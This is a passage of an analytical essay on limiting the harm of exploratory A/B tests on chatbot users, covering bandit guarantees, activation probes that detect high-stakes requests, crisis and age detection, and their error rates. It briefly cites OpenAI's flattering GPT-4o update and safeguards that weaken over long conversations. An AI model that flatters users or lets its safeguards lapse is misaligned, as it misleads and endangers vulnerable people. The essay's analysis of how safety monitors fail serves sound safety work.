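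This kind of guarantee doesn't protect any particular user. The algorithm still tries actions at random to learn, and a total over many rounds can hide serious early mistakes. Farsang and colleagues intend their method for areas such as logistics and finance, where bad outcomes are tolerable but worth avoiding, and contrast these with medicine, where the worst outcome is death.

The expectile also can't help if the only feedback is a thumbs-up or its absence. If the loss is always either 0 or 1 and equals 1 with probability p, the expectile is

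(1 − q) · p / ((1 − q) · p + q · (1 − p))

which rises whenever p rises. The response with the fewest bad ratings therefore wins at every value of q. In the blood-clot example, the assistant would still tell people that they had probably strained a muscle.

A finer loss scale would change this. Suppose a developer knew which users had a clot and assigned a loss of 1 to a missed clot and 0.05 to an ordinary failure to earn a thumbs-up. The two responses would then have almost the same average loss, about 0.02. But at q = 0.2, the expectile would be 0.049 for the reassuring answer and 0.036 for the advice to see a doctor, so the advice is clearly better by this measure.

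### Abstaining when an input is unfamiliar

In Liaw and Plaut's model, a system receives an input and either commits, which means following an existing policy, or abstains. Committing earns at most 1, but its losses have no limit. When the system abstains, it always earns 0 and learns nothing.

The existing policy is known to work well on one kind of input, and inputs further from it are less familiar. Liaw and Plaut also assume that similar inputs have similar rewards, so that the rewards for inputs x and x′ differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. Finally, they assume the inputs are independent draws from one distribution.

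In this model, caution is provably necessary but not always sufficient. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret from that round alone. But if every input is very unfamiliar, the system has no safe way to learn, and the best it can do is abstain every time.

The algorithm draws a boundary at a distance of ln T from the familiar input, where T is the number of rounds, and abstains on everything beyond it. It divides the space inside into small cubes and commits in each cube until evidence shows that doing so causes harm. For a million rounds the boundary is at about 13.8, so with L = 1 the loss from one mistake inside it is at most around 13, which could still be serious.

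Under these assumptions, the average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The speed depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions of the input. Leaving out logarithmic factors and the cost of abstaining beyond the boundary, regret grows as

T^((n + 1)/(n + 2)).

For a million rounds, this is about 32,000 with two dimensions and about 986,000 with 1,000 dimensions. Language models typically represent text with at least 1,000 dimensions, so the guarantee would be practically worthless for a chatbot unless each request were described much more simply. Liaw and Plaut say the result is most meaningful when there are few dimensions.

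The assumption about similar inputs is also doubtful for language. "What dose for my three-year-old?" and "What dose for my three-week-old?" differ by one word, but the same answer could be right for one child and dangerous for the other. A developer could set L high enough to allow for such jumps, but that would also raise the possible loss inside the boundary. Requests aren't independent either, since a user's next message depends on the last reply.

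### Asking an expert

The system could also hand difficult cases to a human. MixUCB, an algorithm by Su and colleagues, finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound and computes the gap between that bound and the action's lower bound. If the gap is at least a threshold Δ, an expert chooses the action. Otherwise the system acts alone.

Su and colleagues proved that if rewards are linear and the confidence bounds are correct, any action the system chooses by itself is at most Δ worse than the best one. This guarantee comes closer than the others to protecting each individual, because it applies in every round and doesn't let gains for one user offset losses for another.

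A smaller Δ gives stronger protection. In the experiments with medical data, Δ was 0.625, and the reward was 1 for a correct classification and 0 for a wrong one. The proof therefore allowed an action whose chance of being right was more than 60 percentage points lower than that of the best available action.

A smaller Δ requires many more questions to the expert. Their limit on the number of questions is

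10 · β · d / Δ²

where d is the number of features and β, which is at least 1, reflects how uncertain the system's estimates are. With d = 12 and β = 1, the limit is about 300 questions at Δ = 0.625 but 48,000 at Δ = 0.05. With 1,000 features, it is 4 million. The limit grows only slowly with the number of users, because the system learns from the expert's choices and needs less help over time.

This worked in small tests of a few hundred rounds. With synthetic data, the version that received only the expert's choice stopped consulting the expert after about 100 rounds. Versions that also received the result, or the expert's predictions for every action, stopped in under 30. When the system acted alone, it never earned the very low rewards that a fully automatic bandit sometimes did. But when the simulated expert often made mistakes, two of the three versions earned less in total than the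 automatic bandit.

MixUCB requests help when it is uncertain, regardless of the stakes. In the blood-clot example, thousands of positive ratings would make the system confident in the wrong answer, so it wouldn't request help.

### What a chatbot lacks

All of these guarantees apply to a number the system records, so they protect users only if that number falls when someone is harmed. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update would probably have passed a rule requiring it to earn at least 95% of the old model's ratings. In code completion, by contrast, a rejected suggestion is immediate and fairly reliable evidence that it was bad, so a budget for losses could work well there.

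Conservative bandits and SEA also need a safe baseline, because a guarantee to do no worse than a model that misses indirect signs of a crisis gives users little protection. The baseline also changes with each release. If each version may get 5% less reward than the one before, ten releases could reduce the reward to 60% of the original without breaking the rule. A developer can prevent this by comparing every release with the same model, though that model will eventually need replacing.

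A harmless way to abstain is rare too. If a parent asks for help because their child has swallowed tablets, silence or a refusal would have a payoff far below 0. The nearest equivalent to harmless abstention is to let the baseline answer, as an eligibility rule does. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm could then identify which requests are too unfamiliar for a new policy, but its proof would apply only if the baseline's answers were reliably safe.

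A general assistant using MixUCB would need experts who can take over a conversation immediately, at any hour and in dozens of languages. For someone writing about ending their life, waiting an hour for the right expert could be worse than getting an ordinary reply from the baseline.

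## How reliably can a system recognise a high-stakes request?

An eligibility rule protects people only if the system recognises their high-stakes requests. Bouneffouf's recommenders could rely on a short list of places, times and companions. But people can ask a chatbot about anything, in any words, so its developer needs a classifier that can handle text unlike its training data. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether such a classifier could use the internal state of the model that answers the request.

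### Reading stakes from a model's activations

A language model converts each token of a text (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, called activations, and transforms that list layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. McKenzie and colleagues built theirs for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, using the activations at layer 31 of 80, where each token has 8,192 numbers.

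Their preferred design, the attention probe, computes two scores for every token. The concept score, c, measures how strongly the token suggests high stakes. The attention score determines the token's weight, w, in an average over the whole text. For a text of n tokens, the output is

p = σ(w₁ · c₁ + w₂ · c₂ + … + wₙ · cₙ)

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weights can decide the result. In one test request, the word "jammer" had a high concept score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes.

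The main advantage of a probe is that it needs little extra compute. It uses activations the assistant already computes to answer, so it adds only about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. Having Llama-3.3-70B reread the conversation and rate it takes about 140 billion per token.

McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes entirely on synthetic text. GPT-4o generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send. In one pair, the high-stakes situation is a science class discovering that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, and the low-stakes one is a class losing interest in its compost bin. This produced about 8,000 messages in English, Hindi, German and French.

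The six test datasets contained medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, conversations involving harmful requests, social media posts about mental health, prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and dialogues in which an assistant uses tools.

### What an AUROC of 0.91 means

The usual measure for a classifier of high-stakes requests is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1. Suppose a classifier gives three high-stakes requests scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three low-stakes requests scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The high-stakes request has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

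The probe's average AUROC over the six datasets was about 0.91, comparable to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that McKenzie and colleagues prompted or trained for the same task. The largest prompted models did somewhat better.

AUROC summarises a classifier's performance across all thresholds, but a deployed system has to use one. In the small example, a threshold just above 0.5 raises no false alarms but misses one of the three high-stakes requests. A threshold of 0.25 catches all three and raises one false alarm. The true-positive rate is the share of high-stakes requests that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of low-stakes requests it flags.

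At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model classifier detected 55%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) therefore overstates the reliability of such probes when its review of earlier work says they can reliably detect high-stakes interactions. It also mentions newer probe designs, which may do better.

Some of the mistakes are easy to understand. The probe flagged a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency". A dangerous request could score lower when it followed a harmless one, such as planning a three-day trip to Barcelona. Blandfort and Graham (2025) later found systematic errors in probes of this kind in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*.

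### A million requests with an imperfect classifier

The assistant in the earlier example receives a million requests, 50,000 of them high-stakes, and explores on 2%. An eligibility rule that uses the best probe at a false-positive rate of 1% misses 57% of the high-stakes requests, or 28,500, and 570 of these get an exploratory response. Without the rule, 1,000 high-stakes requests would get one, so the rule prevents less than half of the exposure.

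At a much lower threshold, the classifier might catch 95% of high-stakes requests and wrongly exclude 30% of the others. It would then miss 2,500 high-stakes requests, and 50 of them would get an exploratory response.

| Eligibility rule | High-stakes requests caught | Low-stakes requests wrongly excluded | Trials on high-stakes requests | Trials on low-stakes requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 19,000 |
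| Best probe | 43% | 1% | 570 | 18,810 |
| Best language-model classifier | 55% | 1% | 450 | 18,810 |
| Low threshold (assumed) | 95% | 30% | 50 | 13,300 |
| Perfect classifier | 100% | 0% | 0 | 19,000 |

With the low threshold, the developer loses 30% of the trials on low-stakes requests. Raising the exploration rate from 2% to about 2.9% would restore the total to 19,000, and about 71 high-stakes requests would then get an exploratory response. That is an eighth as many as with the best probe at a false-positive rate of 1%, for roughly the same amount of learning.

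The 95% catch rate is an assumption and may be slightly optimistic for a probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes caught substantially more high-stakes cases at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%. If scores for high-stakes and low-stakes cases followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.91 would mean catching a little over 91% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 30%. About 85 high-stakes requests, rather than 50, would then get an exploratory response.

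### The cost of a false alarm

A false-positive rate of 30% would be unacceptable for most safety classifiers. If every flag triggered a refusal, the system would turn away 285,000 of 950,000 people with harmless requests. McKenzie and colleagues likewise say that neither their probes nor most of the language models they tested could serve as the only monitor where false positives directly affect users.

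An eligibility rule is different because a wrongly excluded user gets the baseline's answer, which most would have received anyway. At an exploration rate of 2%, only 5,700 of the 285,000 would have had an exploratory response, and the developer loses what it would have learned from those trials. The users lose out only if the exploratory response would have been better.

This difference in costs determines where the threshold should be. Let s be the probability that a request is high-stakes, H the cost of exploring on a high-stakes request, and V the value of a trial on a low-stakes one. If trials on high-stakes requests count as having no value, excluding the request is right when s · H is greater than (1 − s) · V, which means

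s > V / (V + H).

If the harm of exploring on a high-stakes request (H) is 99 times the value of exploring on an ordinary one (V), the assistant should exclude every request with more than a 1% chance of being high-stakes. The best threshold is higher for a classifier that refuses requests, because a false alarm then does much more harm than the loss of one trial.

A developer can't apply this formula directly to a probe's output, because a score of 0.01 doesn't necessarily mean a 1% probability. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes consistently underestimated stakes relative to GPT-4o. A safer method is to label a sample of the assistant's own traffic and choose the threshold that catches enough of the high-stakes cases in it. These labels can also improve the probe. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used significantly improved its performance.

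False alarms are unevenly distributed. A classifier that reacts to alarming words will repeatedly exclude harmless requests that contain them, leaving a gap in the data that a simple count of lost trials does not measure.

### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

Probes and larger models can also work together in a cascade. In the version McKenzie and colleagues tested, the probe scores every case, and a larger language model also scores the cases closest to the median probe score. The final score for those cases is the average of the two. With a trained Llama-3.1-8B as the second classifier, sending it 40% of the cases worked as well as using it alone on all of them. Some combinations did better than either classifier alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two, which suggests that the two classifiers make different kinds of errors.

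Choosing cases near the median score makes sense when half of the cases are high-stakes, as in these tests. If only 5% of requests are high-stakes, the median request is probably about a recipe or a spreadsheet, and the uncertain cases have much higher scores. McKenzie and colleagues say they wouldn't recommend the median rule for a deployed system.

An eligibility rule can reduce computation because only requests that are about to receive an exploratory response need the second check. The assistant can first screen requests using the probe with a low threshold, then draw 2% of the remaining requests at random and run the larger model on those. In the example, the larger model would check 13,350 requests instead of a million. If it caught 80% of the 50 high-stakes requests among them, ten would get an exploratory response.

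The random draw doesn't distort the log as long as both checks depend only on the context, since every request that can pass them has the same 2% chance of being drawn. The second check delays the answer slightly, and it helps less if both classifiers miss the same requests, such as vaguely worded ones. An A/B test that assigns users to versions would have to run the second check on every message from the test group, but this adds only modest computation if that group sends 2% of all messages.

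Only the few requests drawn for exploration need checking, so it matters less that a probe uses very little compute than it would for a monitor that checks all traffic. A developer could skip the probe and have the best available model read every request drawn for exploration.

### Why real traffic is harder

These calculations assume that a classifier would do as well in use as it did in tests. The tests were easier in important ways.

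GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test data, so a probe can score well by reproducing GPT-4o's labels, including the mistaken ones. If GPT-4o tends to label a certain kind of serious question as low-stakes, the probe will probably learn to do the same, and the test will count this as correct.

The tests also left out the difficult cases. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each case from 1 to 10, and McKenzie and colleagues removed those with scores from 4 to 7, along with cases where GPT-4o was not confident. The classifier then only had to separate scores of 1 to 3 from scores of 8 to 10. An assistant also has to handle requests in the middle range, such as someone asking whether they can take ibuprofen for a second week.

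Borderline cases could greatly increase the number of misses. Suppose a quarter of the 50,000 high-stakes requests are borderline, and the classifier catches 95% of the clear ones but only 60% of the borderline ones. It then misses 1,875 clear and 5,000 borderline requests, which raises the number of people who get an exploratory response from 50 to about 138.

Finally, half of each test set was high-stakes. The base rate, the share of all requests that really are high-stakes, doesn't by itself change the true-positive or false-positive rate, but it does change the share of flagged requests that are high-stakes. At the probe's true-positive rate of 43% and false-positive rate of 1%, that share is about 98% in a balanced test set and 69% when 5% of requests are high-stakes. With the low threshold and the same 5% base rate, it is 14%. That is fine for deciding where to explore, but the false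 alarms would overwhelm any staff who had to read every flagged conversation.

Averages over the six datasets also obscure poor results on individual datasets. The probes did worse than nearly all the language models on the mental-health posts, although recognising a person in crisis is a separate problem from recognising high stakes in general.

### How far people agree about stakes

A classifier can't be more accurate than its labels, and people often disagree about stakes. To check GPT-4o's ratings, McKenzie and colleagues rated 20 samples from each test dataset themselves, with two people rating each sample. They then converted the scores to "high" or "low", where random guesses would agree half the time. The two raters agreed with each other in 77.6% of cases, and a rater agreed with GPT-4o in 86.7%.

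The raters agreed least on the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, at 58.3%, partly because many of those prompts required cultural background knowledge. The samples came from datasets with ambiguous cases already removed, so agreement on ordinary requests would probably be lower. With only 20 samples per dataset, all of these figures are imprecise.

Experts also disagree about severity. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes two clinicians who labelled messages to a mental-health chatbot. Of 52 messages they labelled differently, they disagreed about severity in 34 and about the kind of problem in 13. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), six experts reviewed the definitions of five levels of user risk. Only four accepted the definition of "Early Signs", the level at the boundary between ordinary distress and clinical risk, while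 at least five accepted each of the others.

People seem to find it easier to agree on what a request is for. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026) had two reviewers check whether users in 200 real chatbot conversations were seeking legal guidance, and they agreed in 96.5% of cases. The reviewers were correcting a language model's labels rather than labelling from scratch, which may have raised the figure.

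High-stakes requests are hard to recognise partly because "high-stakes" combines several questions. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) describes a more explicit scale for the tools that AI agents use, based on how far an action's effects extend, whether the action can be reversed, and how sensitive the information is. Level 1 is for tools that only read data, level 4 for irreversible actions or system-level permissions, and level 5 for harms such as large-scale damage. If the ratings for a tool differ by two levels or more, a human reviews the case.

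An eligibility rule could handle disagreement more simply, by excluding a request if any rater or model considers it high-stakes. This produces more false alarms, but they do little harm here. No voting rule, however, removes the ambiguity in what counts as high-stakes. If two careful people disagree about one case in five, a true-positive rate of 95% means only that the system catches 95% of the requests that a particular rater or voting rule counts as high-stakes.

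### Topic as a proxy for stakes

Developers could exclude whole topics, such as medicine and law, from exploration instead of rating the stakes of each request. Topics are easier to define than stakes, but they are a poor substitute for them.

Many medical conversations are trivial or have nothing to do with the user's own health. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant from January 2026. About 41% asked for general information, 12% for help with study or research, and 10% for help with medical paperwork. Fewer than one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions. Even among the questions about conditions and care, roughly 12% were about treating minor injuries at home and 7% about skin and hair.

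Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that these categories can hide personal concerns. A question about what high cholesterol means could come from a student or from someone who has just received their test results.

Legal topics have the same problem. Mohseni and Spanakis examined 1,367 conversations with legal content and found that 395 did not seek personal or practical guidance. A user might, for example, want a statute translated or a quiz about contract law. Small classifiers trained to separate such conversations from real requests for guidance classified about 82% to 86% of the human-reviewed set correctly. In 31% of the conversations that did seek guidance, the request came only after the first message, so an assistant that applied its eligibility rule only to the first message would miss those requests.

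Excluding too many requests from exploration is a minor fault, for the reasons given above. Missing a high-stakes request because its topic seems harmless is more dangerous. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) analysed conversations that users of an older chatbot had agreed to share, and found personally identifiable information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Much of this was only the names of people and organisations, which don't by themselves make a request high-stakes. But a topic classifier may label a request to translate a hospital letter as translation, even though the user depends on the assistant to get the dose right.

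A comparison of two studies of the same donated ChatGPT histories, from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, suggests that many people reveal something about their health while asking about something else. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, classified 7.7% of 202,590 conversations as being about health. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found personal health data in 21.3% of a slightly smaller set that left out the least active users. The comparison is only rough, because Zaman and Hoque used a different classifier and a broad definition that included sleep and diet.

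Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rate the safety of ChatGPT's answers. When given no information about the user, the model rated 40% to 48% of conversations about conditions and care as high-risk, depending on the country, but only 8% to 12% of those asking for general health information. A single rule for all medical requests would not account for this difference.

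When the model was also given a profile of each user, built from earlier conversations, it rated as high-risk about one in four of the conversations it had previously rated low-risk. The largest increase was in fitness and lifestyle coaching, where the high-risk share rose from 28–38% to 55–68%. Advice to fast or lift heavy weights may be fine for most adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

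These ratings measure the danger of the answers, not the stakes of the requests, and no clinician checked them. The comparison also covers only users who had revealed relevant information earlier, whose conversations were riskier to begin with. Even so, an assistant that treated fitness as a safe topic for experiments would probably include many people whom a bad answer could harm. The eligibility rule would need access to earlier conversations to identify them, which means storing and reading more sensitive information.

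Some high-stakes requests are about topics that don't seem high-stakes. For example, a request for a command that would delete a family's only photographs is a programming question. A list of excluded topics therefore works best as an addition to a stakes classifier, with the assistant exploring only when neither flags the request.

### The share of health, legal and high-stakes requests

The number of people exposed also depends on how common high-stakes requests are, and the 5% in the example is only an assumption. Health is the best-measured category. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, health made up from 5.4% of conversations in Pakistan to 11.6% in Brazil, but the participants were paid crowdworkers, so these figures don't represent whole countries. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day used ChatGPT for health questions, according to Columbia University's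 *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’*. If 2% of them received an exploratory response, that would be more than 800,000 people a day.

A narrower definition gives a much smaller share. Anthropic examined about 639,000 conversations with its assistant, Claude, from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?*, questions about health and wellness made up 27% of this group. That is about 1.6% of all the conversations.

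Legal requests are harder to count. Mohseni and Spanakis over-sampled legal conversations, so their sample can't show how common these are. Anthropic's figures give a rough upper limit for legal guidance. It was not among the four largest subjects, and the fourth had 11%, so it made up at most 11% of the 38,000 conversations, or less than 0.7% of all conversations. This limit doesn't cover general legal questions or most legal work.

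Estimates of how many legal requests are high-stakes differ even more. ThePrint reports that Anthropic's study rated 94% of the legal questions as high or extremely high-stakes. A Stanford study of about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 classified nearly a quarter of those seeking legal and financial guidance as high-stakes, and 12% of all those that contained a task to act on, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. The two studies include different conversations and define stakes differently, so the gap doesn't mean that either figure is wrong.

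If 12% of the million requests were high-stakes instead of 5%, 1,368 of them would get an exploratory response with the best probe at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 120 would with the assumed low threshold. A developer should therefore measure the base rate in its own traffic, using the same definition of stakes as the eligibility rule.

A topic can make up a small share of conversations and still involve most users. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, 60% of users had at least one conversation about health. A developer who ran A/B tests by user and, for simplicity, excluded anyone who had ever asked a health question would lose most of the potential participants.

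## How reliably can a system recognise a minor or a person in crisis?

If a suicidal child asks for help with fractions, rating the stakes of her request won't exclude her from exploration. The assistant has to work out that she is a child or in crisis from what she has written and how she uses her account.

### How rare crisis messages are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, which fits the figure of more than a million people mentioned earlier. About 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The shares are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages for possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% and 0.03% for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people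 show more than one kind of sign, so the three groups together make up at most 0.37% of weekly users.

OpenAI warned that messages with signs of suicidal thoughts are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can change the numbers significantly. Their rarity also means that even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. A detector might flag 95% of these messages and wrongly flag 1% of all others. In a million messages, 500 of which contain such signs, it would flag 475 correctly and 9,995 wrongly, so only about 4.5% of its alarms would be right.

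Now suppose the developer tries to work back from the alarms to the true share of crisis messages, b. If f is the share of messages that the detector flags, then

b = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Here f is 1.047%, and with the correct false-positive rate of 1% the formula gives 0.05%. If the developer believes that the false-positive rate is 0.9%, the formula gives about 0.16%, three times the true share.

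Both rates are hard to measure. Reviewers who read only the flagged messages will find the false alarms but none of the missed cases. To find the missed cases, they must also read unflagged messages, and only about five in a random 10,000 messages show signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations it selects for their difficulty, and it notes that error rates on those don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI didn't publish either rate for its own detector alongside these estimates, so 95% and 1% are only illustrative.

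An eligibility rule can tolerate this many false alarms, because they exclude only about 1% of the developer's trials. At an exploration rate of 2% and with no rule, ten of the 500 crisis messages would get an exploratory response. With the detector, the rule misses 25 of the 500, and on average one crisis message in every two million messages gets an exploratory response. An assistant that handled a billion messages a day would still give about 500 exploratory responses a day to messages with signs of suicidal thoughts.

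The same detector would be unsuitable for alerting parents, because about 21 of every 22 alerts would be false. A developer has to raise the threshold or have people check the alerts, and either way some real crises will go unreported. At OpenAI, trained reviewers help decide whether to notify a parent.

This may partly explain the results of an outside test. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes testing by the Youth AI Safety Institute of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, to which Fowler belongs. Testers posed as teenagers on new accounts linked to a parent's account and wrote about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour, but no parent got an alert. The wider testing produced four alerts, all for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

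OpenAI disputes the findings. It said that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Fowler replies that alerts also failed well after that. When no alert arrives, the system may have missed the crisis, or it may have detected the crisis but placed it below the threshold for an alert, and families relying on the alerts can't tell which. Parents who haven't linked an account get no notifications at all (Common Sense Media, *ChatGPT for Teens*).

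The testers also checked how often ChatGPT named a hotline in response to prompts that clinical reviewers had marked as needing a crisis resource. It did so in 33% of responses before its new teen version launched in August 2026 and in 23% afterwards. OpenAI told Fried that its own larger data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18. Both claims could be true, because the testers reran a chosen set of prompts and OpenAI counted what real users saw.

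### Signs spread over several conversations

A detector that reads one message at a time will miss the risk in messages that look harmless on their own. Someone who asks how to find a new home for a cat is probably moving house. If the same person wrote the night before that they had decided to end their life, they may be preparing to do so.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as messages accumulate. ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI also said its classifiers had let some content through because they underestimated its severity. Some dangerous states also don't look like distress. The company's example is an enthusiastic user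 who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock.

Outside tests from the same year had similar results. In October, Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT didn't always detect when a teenager was at risk and became less safe in extended conversations. A month later, it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with teen accounts. It credited the companies with improvements in suicide prevention but found systematic failures with conditions including eating disorders, mania and psychosis. A detector trained mostly on explicit statements about suicide would leave many teenagers with these conditions eligible for experiments.

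OpenAI's main answer to the problem of scattered signs is the safety summary, which it described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual summary of earlier statements that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. ChatGPT can use the summary in a later conversation, for example to refuse a detail it would normally give. Mental health experts advised on when to write a summary and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it keeps them only for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation.

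All the evidence on how well this works comes from OpenAI's internal evaluations, which used difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. Within a single long conversation, the company's updates improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

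In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The lower factuality score suggests that some summaries contain mistakes about what the person wrote. The scores cover only summaries the system wrote, so they miss the more dangerous error of failing to write one when it was needed. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without the summaries, so the summaries probably do little harm to ordinary use.

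An eligibility rule could treat such a note as part of the context x. The person asking about the cat would then stay on the baseline policy even in a new chat. The developer would have to decide how long a warning should last, and here false alarms become a bigger problem than they are for single messages. Suppose someone in no distress sends 50 messages a week, and the detector wrongly flags each with a probability of 1%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

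1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

A rule that barred people for a week after a single flag would exclude two in five of these users. In practice, the errors would cluster on people who write about dark subjects, such as crime novelists, so fewer users would be affected, but they would be affected repeatedly. If a larger model checked each flag before it had a lasting effect, fewer users would be wrongly excluded.

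### Routing sensitive messages

ChatGPT also responds to signs of distress through its safety router, which OpenAI began testing in September 2025. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Turley addressed what he called "strong reactions" to GPT-4o's responses and said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Users who didn't ask may not have known that a different model was answering.

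OpenAI's router used to send sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models. In October 2025, OpenAI said that the router now sent them to GPT-5 Instant, which replies faster, if the user had selected automatic mode or a model that doesn't reason at length. This is OpenAI's most recent detailed description of the router, but the company has since replaced its default model and may have changed the router too.

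The router chooses a model, and no public evidence suggests that it also controls experiments. In principle it could, by setting the exploration rate to zero for any message it recognises as sensitive. But it works message by message and switches models only temporarily, so a rule built directly on it might make the child eligible for experiments again when she returned to her fractions.

### Predicting a user's age

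A few sentences may reveal that a user is in crisis, but often only a user's habits suggest that they are a minor. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is usually active, their usage patterns over time and the age they gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics the person discusses.

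ChatGPT automatically places users in its teen version, announced in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), if the model estimates that they are under 18 or if they state an age from 13 to 17. The teen version restricts content such as graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges and sexual role-play. The prediction can change, so an adult who has used ordinary ChatGPT for months may find their account moved to the teen version and receive an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can do so through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie, a photo of a government ID or, in some countries, both.

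It is less clear what happens when a user's age is unknown. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would default to the under-18 experience if it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information. Its January 2026 announcement promised only "a safer experience" in such cases. By October 2026, OpenAI was telling Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users meanwhile get added content protections that are weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens.

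Two weeks is a long time for an experiment. A system that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor has done with its coding agent, would go through 67 versions in that time. To exclude minors, a developer would have to exclude new accounts until an age prediction was available, and so would learn nothing from people in their first days with the assistant.

### Missed minors and misplaced adults

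OpenAI's announcement of age prediction gave no error rates. Since early 2026, press reports have said that the system at one point misidentified about 12% of underage users as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* both give this figure, but they took it from the same Wall Street Journal report, so they are not independent evidence for it. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would be completely foolproof.

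If the rate was right, the system recognised 88% of minors. Both outlets reported that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so the system would have misclassified about 12 million of them as adults. An A/B test on 2% of supposed adults would have included about 240,000 of these minors. The rate may have improved since. Measuring it also required some way of identifying minors, which could introduce errors.

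No comparable figure exists for adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adult subscribers stuck in the teen version, and suggests that a new account, late-night use or questions on topics that interest teenagers might be the cause. These complaints show that the error happens, but not how often. Even a low error rate would affect many people, because adults probably far outnumber minors. Suppose that 100,000 of a million users are minors, and that the system recognises 88% of them but misclassifies 5% of the adults. It would place 88,000 minors and 45,000 adults in the teen version, so about a third of the people there would be adults.

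Fowler's colleagues tested the opposite error, in which the system classifies a minor as an adult. Over one week they sent ChatGPT roughly 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, writing about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. The accounts stayed in the adult version, even after the testers wrote repeatedly that they were 13 and ChatGPT began one sentence with "At 13".

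The test lasted one week, but OpenAI says a prediction can take two, so the test can't show that the accounts would never have switched. OpenAI also says it deliberately relies on several signals rather than on a stated age alone. This makes some sense, because a parent may type a question in a child's voice and a novelist may write as a 13-year-old. Moving these adults into the teen version would restrict what they can read and might force them to send a selfie to a third party.

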